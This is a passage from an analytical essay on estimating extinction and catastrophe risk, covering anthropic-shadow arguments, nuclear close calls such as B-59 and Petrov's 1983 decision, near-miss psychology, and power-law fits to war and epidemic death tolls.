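The chance that they are alive to look is:

chance of survival = (1 − *pe*)^*n*

Multiplying the two gives (1 − *p*)^*n*, the ordinary chance of *n* years without a war. This is Thomas's cancellation again. The table shows the calculation for 81 years at a yearly risk of 3 percent. The last column shows how strongly the record would favour a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over 3 percent for someone who rejects Thomas's reply and treats survival as no evidence.

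| Chance that a war kills everyone | Chance of survival | Chance of no war, given survival | The two multiplied | Ratio for 0.1 percent, ignoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 10.9 |
| 1 percent | 0.98 | 0.087 | 0.085 | 10.6 |
| 10 percent | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.085 | 8.6 |
| 50 percent | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 3.3 |
| 100 percent | 0.085 | 1 | 0.085 | 1 |

The dispute over the shadow affects only the last column, and makes a large difference only near the bottom. If every nuclear war killed everyone, survivors would be certain to find a peaceful record, and a believer in the shadow could dismiss that record as evidence. If one war in a hundred did, the ratio would fall from 10.9 to 10.6, a change far smaller than the other uncertainties about nuclear risk. The relevant chance of extinction is also an average over every kind of attack, including a single bomb, which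 would have had almost no chance of ending the species.

So the less lethal a hazard is, the less the record is censored. This means a sceptic can't consistently make both of two arguments. The first is that nuclear war, like plague, was never an extinction-level hazard, so surviving the Cold War shows nothing about hazards that are. The second is that the nuclear peace is worthless as evidence because only survivors can observe it, which requires nuclear war to be likely to kill everyone. Anyone who accepts current estimates that even a very large war would leave some people alive has to count the 81 years without nuclear war as evidence about prevention. They can still say that 81 years is a short run, or that preventing nuclear war is a poor guide to preventing something else.

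A sceptic who believes that nuclear war would have ended humanity has more room to argue that our survival distorts the record, but must also answer Thomas's argument and explain why people who survived the safer gun should not keep it.

### The long record of natural hazards

Humanity has a much longer record with natural dangers, and surviving them does provide evidence about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, the chance of lasting that long shrinks exponentially as the risk rises. They compared the chance of survival at each possible risk with the chance at a very low risk of 1 in 100 million a year. At 1 in 14,000, survival would be a million times less probable than at this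 baseline, so they considered any higher risk almost certainly ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, survival would be ten times less probable, which is enough for modest confidence that the risk is lower than that. If the count starts about 2 million years ago with the genus *Homo*, this second bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

These figures cover every natural cause, including unknown ones, but they are evidence only that extinction-level natural disasters are rare. Early humans had no way to deflect an asteroid or prepare for a supervolcano, so their survival doesn't show that they managed these dangers. The bounds also don't apply to nuclear weapons or other dangers that early humans never faced. Applying the same method to the 81 years since 1945 shows only, with modest confidence, that the yearly risk of extinction has been below about 2.8 percent.

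Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their result against the anthropic shadow. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its own past, in which case any species able to do so will find a long history. They modelled this possibility in four ways. When the step to science could come at any moment by chance, the correction to their result stayed within a factor of 2, however slow the step was on average. If extinction were very likely, most of the few species that reached science would have done so early and would have a short history, but humanity's is long.

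The bias became severe only when an early start was almost impossible, for instance if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. The researchers found this implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also checked their bounds against records that do not depend on human survival. Typical extinction rates for mammals are below the bounds, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

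Thomas thinks even this modest correction is a mistake. It takes for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce scientists, but that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including everything known in the evidence restores the original bounds. The same reasoning tightens Tegmark and Bostrom's result, which was that sterilising events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average, at 95 percent confidence. Thomas's version of their model raises this figure to about 4.5 billion years.

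### Arguments that count observers

Even a disaster that spares the species can reduce the number of people who come later, and some defenders of the shadow use this in their argument. In 2026 an online essayist simulated 100,000 worlds to see how large the effect might be. Each world began with ten people, grew towards a population limit, and died out if fewer than one person remained. Disasters came in fifty equally likely sizes, from killing 2 percent of the population to killing everyone. The essayist then asked what an average inhabitant who knew their own world's past perfectly would conclude about how often disasters of each size occur.

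In the first version of the simulation, the distortion was surprisingly small for anything short of extinction, because populations soon grew back. The essayist then let the worst disasters do lasting damage to a world's growth and to the number of people it could support. A larger share of inhabitants then lived in worlds that had escaped such disasters, and the average inhabitant judged the most severe survivable disasters to be about half as frequent as they were. The essayist warned that the result was sensitive to the settings, that the worlds were not realistic, and that the simulation was not meant to measure the effect in the real world. The essayist suspected that the real effect was larger, but for reasons outside the model, including the number of apparent close calls.

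The simulation cannot settle the argument with Thomas because every world in it faced the same risks, so an inhabitant's survival could not be evidence of living in a safer one. The twofold gap is therefore a case of step (B), because the design excluded step (A). Using that gap to double an estimate of nuclear risk would repeat the mistake made with the factor of 5.5.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, gives the most developed defence of the shadow and applies it to nuclear war. He counts as observers only people able to think about questions like this one, and hardly any existed before the 1970s. A nuclear war would destroy the main university centres, so he thinks it could count as the extinction of these observers even if billions of other people survived. In the formula, *e* would then be the chance that a war leaves nobody able to ask such questions, which could be high. This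 is the best way to argue that the record of nuclear peace is heavily censored without claiming that nuclear war would end the species.

The cancellation still works under this definition. A world with frequent war is less likely to contain anyone asking the question, so the fact that people are asking it is evidence against such a world. Turchin similarly reasons that people would be unlikely to find themselves 75 years into the nuclear age if nuclear war typically came within about ten years, so a typical wait of a hundred years fits the record better. He also says in the same paper that the selection effect for nuclear war should not be strong, since a war is unlikely to kill everyone.

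To escape the cancellation, a defender needs a rule for how people should reason about their own place among all observers. Philosophers have two main candidates. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the actual observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your own existence as evidence for worlds with many observers.

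Rose (2024) opened an online discussion of Thomas's paper in which readers tried out both rules. One participant, Trammell, imagined a planet that lasts at most two years and faces a yearly risk of destruction of either 50 or 10 percent, each equally likely at the start. People who reach the second year should lower their probability for the higher risk from 50 to about 36 percent. Both rules give that answer, and so does ordinary reasoning without any rule about observers. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, showed that with two such planets the self-sampling assumption gives about 39 percent, which leaves a slight shadow, though most of the reassurance remains. A full shadow would keep the probability at 50 percent, but that requires a reference class containing only people at the same stage of their planet's history, which Finnveden called "kind of a wild reference class".

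Crisford had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier. The anthropic shadow works if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in history, but it isn't clear what "the same point" means on another planet. He adds that Bostrom held in *Anthropic Bias* that sound conclusions of this kind should not depend much on the choice of reference class. The anthropic shadow, which Bostrom helped introduce, does badly by that standard.

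Some arguments from the number of observers are pessimistic without relying on an anthropic shadow. The doomsday argument holds that being among the earliest humans would be surprising if trillions of people were still to come, and less surprising if humanity's future were short, so a short future is more probable than it looked. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 percent. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds that the argument is much weaker if there are many civilisations, though the conclusion remains mildly pessimistic under many reasonable starting assumptions. The argument cancels out completely if people regard themselves as random picks from all the observers who might have existed. A yearly risk of 0.2 percent is also consistent with the nuclear record, since at that rate 81 years without a catastrophe would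 happen about 85 percent of the time.

In another defence, Turchin supposes there are 10,000 risky planets, each with a 1 percent chance of keeping its life, and only 10 safe ones. About 100 risky planets and 10 safe ones will end up with observers, so most observers owe their existence to luck. The arithmetic is right, but survival is still informative, because it shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Risky planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at first, but by only 10 to 1 among the survivors. Observers should still expect to be on a risky planet, but only because such planets were so common to begin with, and astronomers and geologists would have to support that claim with other evidence.

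Turchin also worries that if Earth has avoided some overdue catastrophe by chance, a small new disturbance could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfull balloon. His main concern is runaway global warming. An online version of *A Pin and a Balloon* compares the situation to a bomber that flies home full of holes and then breaks up on landing, the one thing it has not done since it was hit. This worry holds even though the anthropic shadow argument fails, because it concerns actions that have no precedent. The flight home was good evidence that the plane could stay in the air, but it was not evidence about the landing, even after correcting for survivorship.

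## Close calls: signs of control or of luck

The 81 years without a nuclear attack make a high yearly risk unlikely, but they don't show whether skill or luck prevented one. Close calls can help us tell, because historians can often find out what kept an event such as a false missile warning from leading to disaster. If a safeguard designed for that purpose worked, it will probably work again, but if the outcome depended on one exhausted officer's mood, we can't rely on the next officer to act the same way.

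Much of the discussion starts from *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Lewis and colleagues list thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think misjudgment, error or a worsening conflict brought nuclear weapons close to use. They conclude that the world has been lucky. Three of the cases, from 1962, 1979 and 1983, are well enough documented to test that conclusion.

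### The submarine B-59, October 1962

Four Soviet submarines left the Arctic for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying nuclear arms. By the last week of October, the United States had blockaded the island and its navy was hunting the submarines. Washington had told Moscow that its ships would drop practice depth charges as a signal to surface, but according to Lewis and colleagues, nobody told the captains. On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was about 50°C, men were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

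Accounts differ on what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, says in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the boat was still under water when Savitsky, after hours of explosions against the hull, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, calmed down and surfaced.

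The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, follows a version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Ketov says B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew over, shining searchlights and firing cannon. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo.

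Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only public account, the 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, leaves out the nuclear torpedo and his own part. He describes the gunfire and the blinding lights. He says the captain could have dived on instinct, and then nobody below would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the boat or around it.

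In both versions, judgement on the spot stopped the escalation, though a blocked stairway helped in one. Historians have not settled whether a rule helped too. Lewis and colleagues report that three senior officers had to agree before firing on B-59, while only the captain and the political officer had to agree on the other boats. The National Security Archive's history mentions no such rule, and it counts one nuclear torpedo per boat rather than the three that Lewis and colleagues report. If the rule existed, the other three submarines lacked this protection. Requiring a second officer's consent could also backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, the captain of B-130 ordered torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance.

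Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet submarine commanders to contemplate nuclear use more than once. American forces did not know of this danger, so they could not have considered it when deciding how hard to press the submarines.

### The false attack of 9 November 1979

The second case happened in peacetime. Screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a Soviet strike on its way, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack and appeared at four command posts at once, which made a local fault seem unlikely. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to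 their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm ended after about six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. Lewis and colleagues credit a radar system instead. Either way, a designed safeguard worked. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that satellites look for the heat of rocket motors while ground radars track the missiles themselves, so one misleading signal should not affect both. Some of these sensors also sent their data straight to all four command posts, so staff could check NORAD's picture against information that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

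The cause remains uncertain. Lewis and colleagues repeat the usual story that somebody left an exercise tape in the system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software simulating an attack, which was being used to test the computers, somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

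Historians also disagree about when a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of an attack by more than 200 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was about to ring the president when a third cancelled the alarm. The 2012 history dates the calls to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues date them to 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip set off another false warning. The later date looks more likely because the chip replaced zeros with twos in messages that should have reported no missiles, which could produce a figure like 2,200, and because that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning.

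### Petrov's decision, September 1983

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Lewis and colleagues, who rely largely on interviews Petrov gave two decades later, he had to inform his superiors at once because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

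Petrov found the warning odd. Under Soviet doctrine, an American first strike would involve far more than the five missiles reported, and the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had registered reflected sunlight as launches.

Petrov's judgement stopped this alarm from going further, but it is less clear that war would have followed without him. Lewis and colleagues allow that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion. They also cite a former head of nuclear command and control on the Soviet General Staff, who said such alarms were frequent. If so, Petrov's superiors had their own reasons to distrust the satellites, and this alarm was less dangerous than it sounds. But it would also mean that there were many more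 alarms than any list contains. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, and he would not have had that reason if it had shown more than a thousand, as the glitch at NORAD did.

### From close calls to a yearly risk

Close calls can be turned into an estimate of risk with a simple model:

rate of war = rate of close calls × chance that one escalates

The model leaves out any war that a leader starts deliberately. Thirteen close calls in the 69 years from 1945 to 2014 give a rate of about 0.19 a year. If each call carried a 1 percent chance of war, the probability that none of the thirteen would lead to war is 0.99^13, or 0.88. If each carried a 10 percent chance, that probability is 0.25. The peaceful outcome favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which is modest evidence. The table adds a version with 40 close calls, an arbitrary number, to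 show how much the result depends on the count.

| Chance that a close call leads to war | No war in 13 calls | No war in 40 calls | Yearly risk with 13 calls | Yearly risk with 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.19 percent | 0.58 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.25 | 0.015 | 1.9 percent | 5.8 percent |

The count of close calls is certainly incomplete. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more than the thirteen they list. They know little about China or North Korea, and they deliberately left out weapons accidents. Two years later, Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, counted twelve. Bennett lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it, and thirteen others in which a weapon nearly went off by accident or without authorization. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, calls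 her own timeline "likely very incomplete".

In American records, the number of close calls depends heavily on the definition. Between January 1979 and June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's figures, duty officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four times they went up a level, to a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders, but they never reached the third level, which brings in the president. Only two of these four alarms are among the Chatham House thirteen. One of the missing two is the subject of the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 3 October 1979, radar appeared to show a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, and Brzezinski's military assistant wondered how to spend his last four or five minutes. The radar had picked up a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

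A longer list of close calls barely changes the estimated risk of war, because two effects nearly cancel. More calls mean a higher risk if the chance of escalation per call stays fixed, but surviving 40 calls is also much better evidence than surviving thirteen that each was unlikely to escalate. By the 95 percent test applied earlier to the quiet years, thirteen peaceful endings become surprising if the chance per call is above about 21 percent, and 40 become surprising above about 7 percent. Multiplied by the number of calls a year, both figures give an upper limit of roughly 4 percent a year, which is what 69 quiet years give without any list. The list adds information only when somebody judges the chance of escalation from how the calls ended.

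The thirteen close calls were not equally dangerous either. Suppose that one had a 50 percent chance of leading to war and the other twelve had 0.1 percent each. The average is then 3.9 percent. Thirteen calls at that average would have a 59 percent chance of all ending peacefully, but the real chance was 49 percent, so using the average understates how lucky the peace was. The calls were also not independent. Four came from the Cuban missile crisis and its aftermath, three of them within a few days in October, and if any one had started a war, the others would have become part of it.

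"Escalates" also covers several steps. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, the Americans would still have had to choose a response, so people exaggerate when they quote the chance of a nuclear attack as if it were the chance of a general war. For all these reasons, the figures of 0.88 and 0.25 illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of what happened.

### Three explanations of why the calls ended well

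In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power, where people do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, was that such organisations put safety first, duplicate vital equipment and people, let junior staff stop an operation, and train constantly. The 1979 alarm fits this theory well, because a second set of sensors contradicted the first and staff knew to check it.

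Critics reply that a carrier launches aircraft every day and soon learns of its mistakes, while no nuclear command has ever been tested by a real attack. The theory's defenders can answer that American warning staff held 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months, besides dealing with the 147 possible threats, and so had a great deal of practice at recognising false signals. But none of this gave them practice at recognising a real attack, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have coped with one that arrived amid erroneous data.

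The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and where events move too fast for people to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared this theory with high-reliability theory, using the history of American nuclear forces. He had expected that history to support high-reliability theory, but he found so many dangerous incidents that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide.

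Lewis and colleagues retell one of Sagan's examples, from the same day as the B-59 incident. An American spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters chased it. Two American fighters took off to escort it home. They carried nuclear missiles because the crisis had raised the alert level, and only the pilots' discipline kept them from firing one. The alert was meant to protect the country, but it had removed a safeguard. Similarly, the false warning of an attack in 1979 came from software meant to test the warning system.

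The obvious objection is that none of these accidents led to nuclear war. Perrow's theory doesn't specify how often accidents should happen, so almost any record is compatible with it, and in 1979 events did not move too fast, since six minutes were enough to check the satellites. Sagan's answer, as the National Security Archive summarises it, is that timing helped. Officials might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the faulty chip produced false missile warnings, missiles launched in a Soviet training exercise had set off one of the four second-level alarms.

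Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 Chatham House report, puts more weight on luck. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that experts are overconfident about how far leaders can manage nuclear crises. He uses "luck" to mean that whatever prevented a disaster lay outside the control of those in charge, or that their controls had failed, and not just that the disaster was improbable. The 2014 report similarly says that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol", prevented disaster on several occasions.

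A defender of the institutions can argue that an officer's caution is more than luck. Armed forces choose and train these people, and governments keep them in the chain of command so that somebody can question a machine's warning. Another of the thirteen cases supports this. In November 1962 the British and American handlers of Oleg Penkovsky, a spy in Moscow, received his coded signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. The British officer guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and broken his code, and told nobody. The American passed the warning to his superiors, who made further checks, and neither man's response led to war.

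That defence works best when there is time and someone else to consult. It is weaker for B-59, because the same navy chose and trained both Arkhipov and Savitsky. Nobody knows how many of its officers would have acted like Arkhipov rather than Savitsky, and two men are too few to tell. Pelopidas's argument is strongest in cases like this, where communications had failed and the decision fell to whoever was on board.

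### Why the same event can reassure or alarm

People tend to judge close calls much as they judge successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave students and people working for NASA a story about a manager running an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the ending varied: the mission succeeded, failed because of a design flaw, or survived the flaw only because the craft happened to be facing the right way. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

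In a second study, participants operating a simulated Mars rover chose whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on more often than those who didn't, although both groups had the same information about the chance of damage.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) then showed in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect of a near miss depends on how it is described. They studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and included people with real experience of such hazards. Participants who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Details that made the escape look like a disaster that almost happened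 countered this effect, and participants took more precautions.

Officials have described the NORAD false alarms both as signs of control and as signs of luck. Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 alarms that "the total system worked properly", because people had caught the machine's error. In 1985 the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, told a committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of those years. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter of "tremendous danger". The Pentagon's draft reply dismissed his concern as inaccurate and unacceptable.

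Some reassurance is justified, though. Nobody knew the odds of nuclear war, so each peaceful ending is some evidence that the chance of escalation was low. The rover's operators already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the risk from earlier escapes. The error is to take more comfort than the evidence allows. Thirteen peaceful endings are about 3.5 times as likely if the chance of escalation was 1 percent in each case as they are if it was 10 percent.

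Asking what else would have had to go wrong is more useful than labelling a close call as control or luck. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines, but they would have needed orders from senior civilian and military leaders to attack, and within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. In 1983 Petrov's superiors could still have prevented a launch after the alarm. On the submarine B-59, if Ketov's version is right, an order only had to be passed down a stairway to the torpedo officer. The American alarms are fair evidence that cross-checks between sensors work in peacetime. The only evidence about a crisis in which a commander is cut off and believes that war has begun comes from a single evening, when the outcome depended on what Arkhipov could see from the tower.

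## Estimating total disasters from large ones

Statisticians use the death tolls of past wars and epidemics to estimate how often larger ones will occur. Dutch engineers took the same approach to sea levels when they decided how high to build their dykes. If this approach worked for extinction, humanity's experience of lesser disasters would let us estimate the odds of a total one, and the sceptics would be wrong to dismiss that experience.

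### Heavy tails and power laws

Some quantities stay close to their average. The tallest man on record, for example, was less than twice as tall as a typical one. Other quantities have a heavy tail, meaning that values many times larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* describes what would happen if Americans' heights had a heavy tail but the same average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

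The usual formula for a heavy tail is the power law:

P(size > x) = (m / x)^a

Here *m* is the smallest size in the count, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly larger events become rarer. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare if *a* is 1, but only about three times as rare if *a* is 0.5. When *a* is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. A single new disaster can then multiply the average of the events seen so far, which makes that average a poor guide.

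In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson points out that an exponent below 1 implies that most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events. With an exponent of 0.53, for instance, disasters that kill 10 to 20 million people are rarer than those that kill 5 to 10 million, but they account for about 39 percent more deaths. From published studies he takes exponents of about 1.4 for deaths in floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks, and 0.41 for deaths in war. He concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing enormous ones.

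### Curves fitted to wars and epidemics

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) fitted a power law to the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The power law fits well for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with *a* at 0.53 ± 0.07. (Clauset reports 1.53 because he gives the exponent for the chance of a given size, not the chance of exceeding it.) Under Clauset's model, the relative quiet since 1945 would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a lasting change. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) repeats this fit and adds that civil wars also vary enormously in size, although they tend to kill fewer people and last longer.

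*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers conflicts since AD 1 and also counts civilian deaths. It includes 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, a few of them mass killings by dictatorships rather than wars. For the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths, *a* is about 0.67. Historians' figures for ancient wars are often little better than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis many times, leaving out some conflicts or varying the death estimates, and found that the tail stayed about as heavy.

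Cirillo and Taleb then did the same for disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They used 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19, and described a "potentially existential risk for humanity". They based their curve on the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. It implies an exponent of about 0.62, but with so few cases, one standard error either way gives a range of 0.47 to 0.91.

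Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, instead measured the share of the world's population that an epidemic killed per year. They listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, though they had death tolls and durations for only 182, and found an exponent of 0.71. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments then began to cut epidemics short. The frequency of new epidemics varied ninefold over the period, so they let it change over time. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event when it happened and is now a once-in-400-years event. If new diseases emerged three times as often as they do now, one would occur about every 127 years.

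### From 10 million deaths to 8 billion

To see what these curves imply about extinction, take all disasters that kill more than 10 million people and ask what share would kill more than 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. The second number is 800 times the first, so with Clauset's exponent the answer is:

(10 million / 8 billion)^0.53 = about 1 in 35

With an exponent of 1, the answer would be 1 in 800. Even within the uncertainty Clauset reports for his exponent, it ranges from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 55.

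No disaster can kill more people than there are, yet the formula assigns nearly 3 percent of large disasters to this impossible range. This is even odder because Clauset's data count only deaths in battle. The curve must therefore bend downward somewhere before it reaches 8 billion deaths. An exponent of 1 has the same problem, but it puts only 1 in 800 large disasters in the impossible range, which is small enough to overlook. At 1 in 35, the result depends heavily on what we assume would happen in those disasters instead, and the formula gives no basis for choosing. They might kill everyone, leave a few million people alive, or be stopped much earlier.

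In a conference abstract on their epidemic data, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment took only a year to arrive. The most intense epidemic in their record, the 1918 influenza, killed 0.57 percent of humanity a year. Killing half of humanity within a year would require nearly 90 times that intensity and would still leave 4 billion people alive.

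Analysts in other fields extrapolate further. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study for insurers, uses power laws to estimate the frequency of cyberattacks up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest in its data, the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software. Insurers at least don't have to extrapolate so close to a fixed limit like the one the world's population sets on deaths.

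### Why the data cannot choose the curve

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral tested whether the epidemic data require a power law. He found that a log-normal curve, on which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell shape, fitted Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics just as well. Its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and its average is finite. When Corral generated 72 artificial epidemics from the log-normal curve and ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on them, he got the same patterns that they had taken as signs of a power law.

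He also found that the exponent depends on the minimum death toll used. It was 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths and rose as he raised the threshold, as it does with log-normal data. A power law fit about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's checks with altered and missing death tolls don't address this objection, because they test sensitivity to errors and gaps in the data, not the choice of curve.

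The table shows the result of applying each fit to the question about 10 million and 8 billion deaths. The log-normal figure is derived from the curve Corral fitted.

| Fit | Exponent *a* | Share of disasters above 10 million deaths that would exceed 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, Clauset | 0.53 | 1 in 35 |
| Armed conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 1 in 87 |
| Epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 1 in 62 |
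| Same epidemics, power law from 33,000 deaths, Corral | 0.34 | 1 in 10 |
| Same epidemics, log-normal, Corral | none | 1 in 200 |

One set of 72 epidemics therefore supports answers that differ by a factor of 20. The log-normal doesn't remove the problem, since it also gives a noticeable chance to death tolls larger than the human population. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), a longer version of the argument, claims only that the evidence for the power law is inconclusive, not that the power law is wrong.

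Far more depends on how the curve bends near the limit. Hanson compares two rules. Under a hard cutoff, any disaster that would have killed more than 8 billion people kills everyone. Under a soft cutoff, the number of deaths *D* approaches the total population *T* only gradually as the strength of the disaster, *S*, increases:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with a strength of 8 billion would kill half of humanity, and one ten times as strong would leave about one person in eleven alive.

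Cirillo and Taleb use a third rule. They stretch the scale of deaths so that killing half of humanity counts as about 0.7 world populations, killing 99 percent counts as 4.6, and killing everyone is infinitely far away. They designed it to estimate the average death toll, not the odds of extinction, but it can serve for both. With Clauset's exponent, the three rules give these chances that a disaster with more than 10 million deaths leaves fewer than 100 people alive:

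| Rule | Chance of fewer than 100 survivors |
|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 1 in 35 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale | 1 in 160 |
| Hanson's soft cutoff | 1 in 530,000 |

The three rules differ by only about 1 percent for a disaster with 140 million deaths, about the toll that Cirillo and Taleb give for the Black Death, so no list of past wars or plagues could distinguish them. Hanson's own figures, which use a curve for war deaths, also differ widely on the risk of extinction. The hard cutoff gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that everyone dies, and the soft cutoff gives less than 1 in 3 million.

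Cirillo and Taleb accept that the observed tail looks the same with or without a ceiling, and write that "no model will be able to see the difference". They think careful reasoning about the ceiling has to come first. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, replies that their stretched scale is arbitrary and has no physical basis, though he says his own alternatives are arbitrary too. He thinks the underlying problem is that far too few events fall in the part of the tail where rival curves differ.

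Past disasters look closer to extinction when deaths are counted as a share of humanity, but they still fall short of it. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Black Death killed about 35 percent of the world's population, and the deadliest conflict, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed 19 percent. Extinction today would require 58 times as many deaths as the Black Death, but only about three times the share of the population. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* objects to using shares for wars, because this assumes that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population grew.

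Past disasters may also understate the danger. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. If so, the largest possible disaster is bigger than it used to be, and the older data come from a time when no war could reach everyone.

### Why the last survivors differ from the first victims

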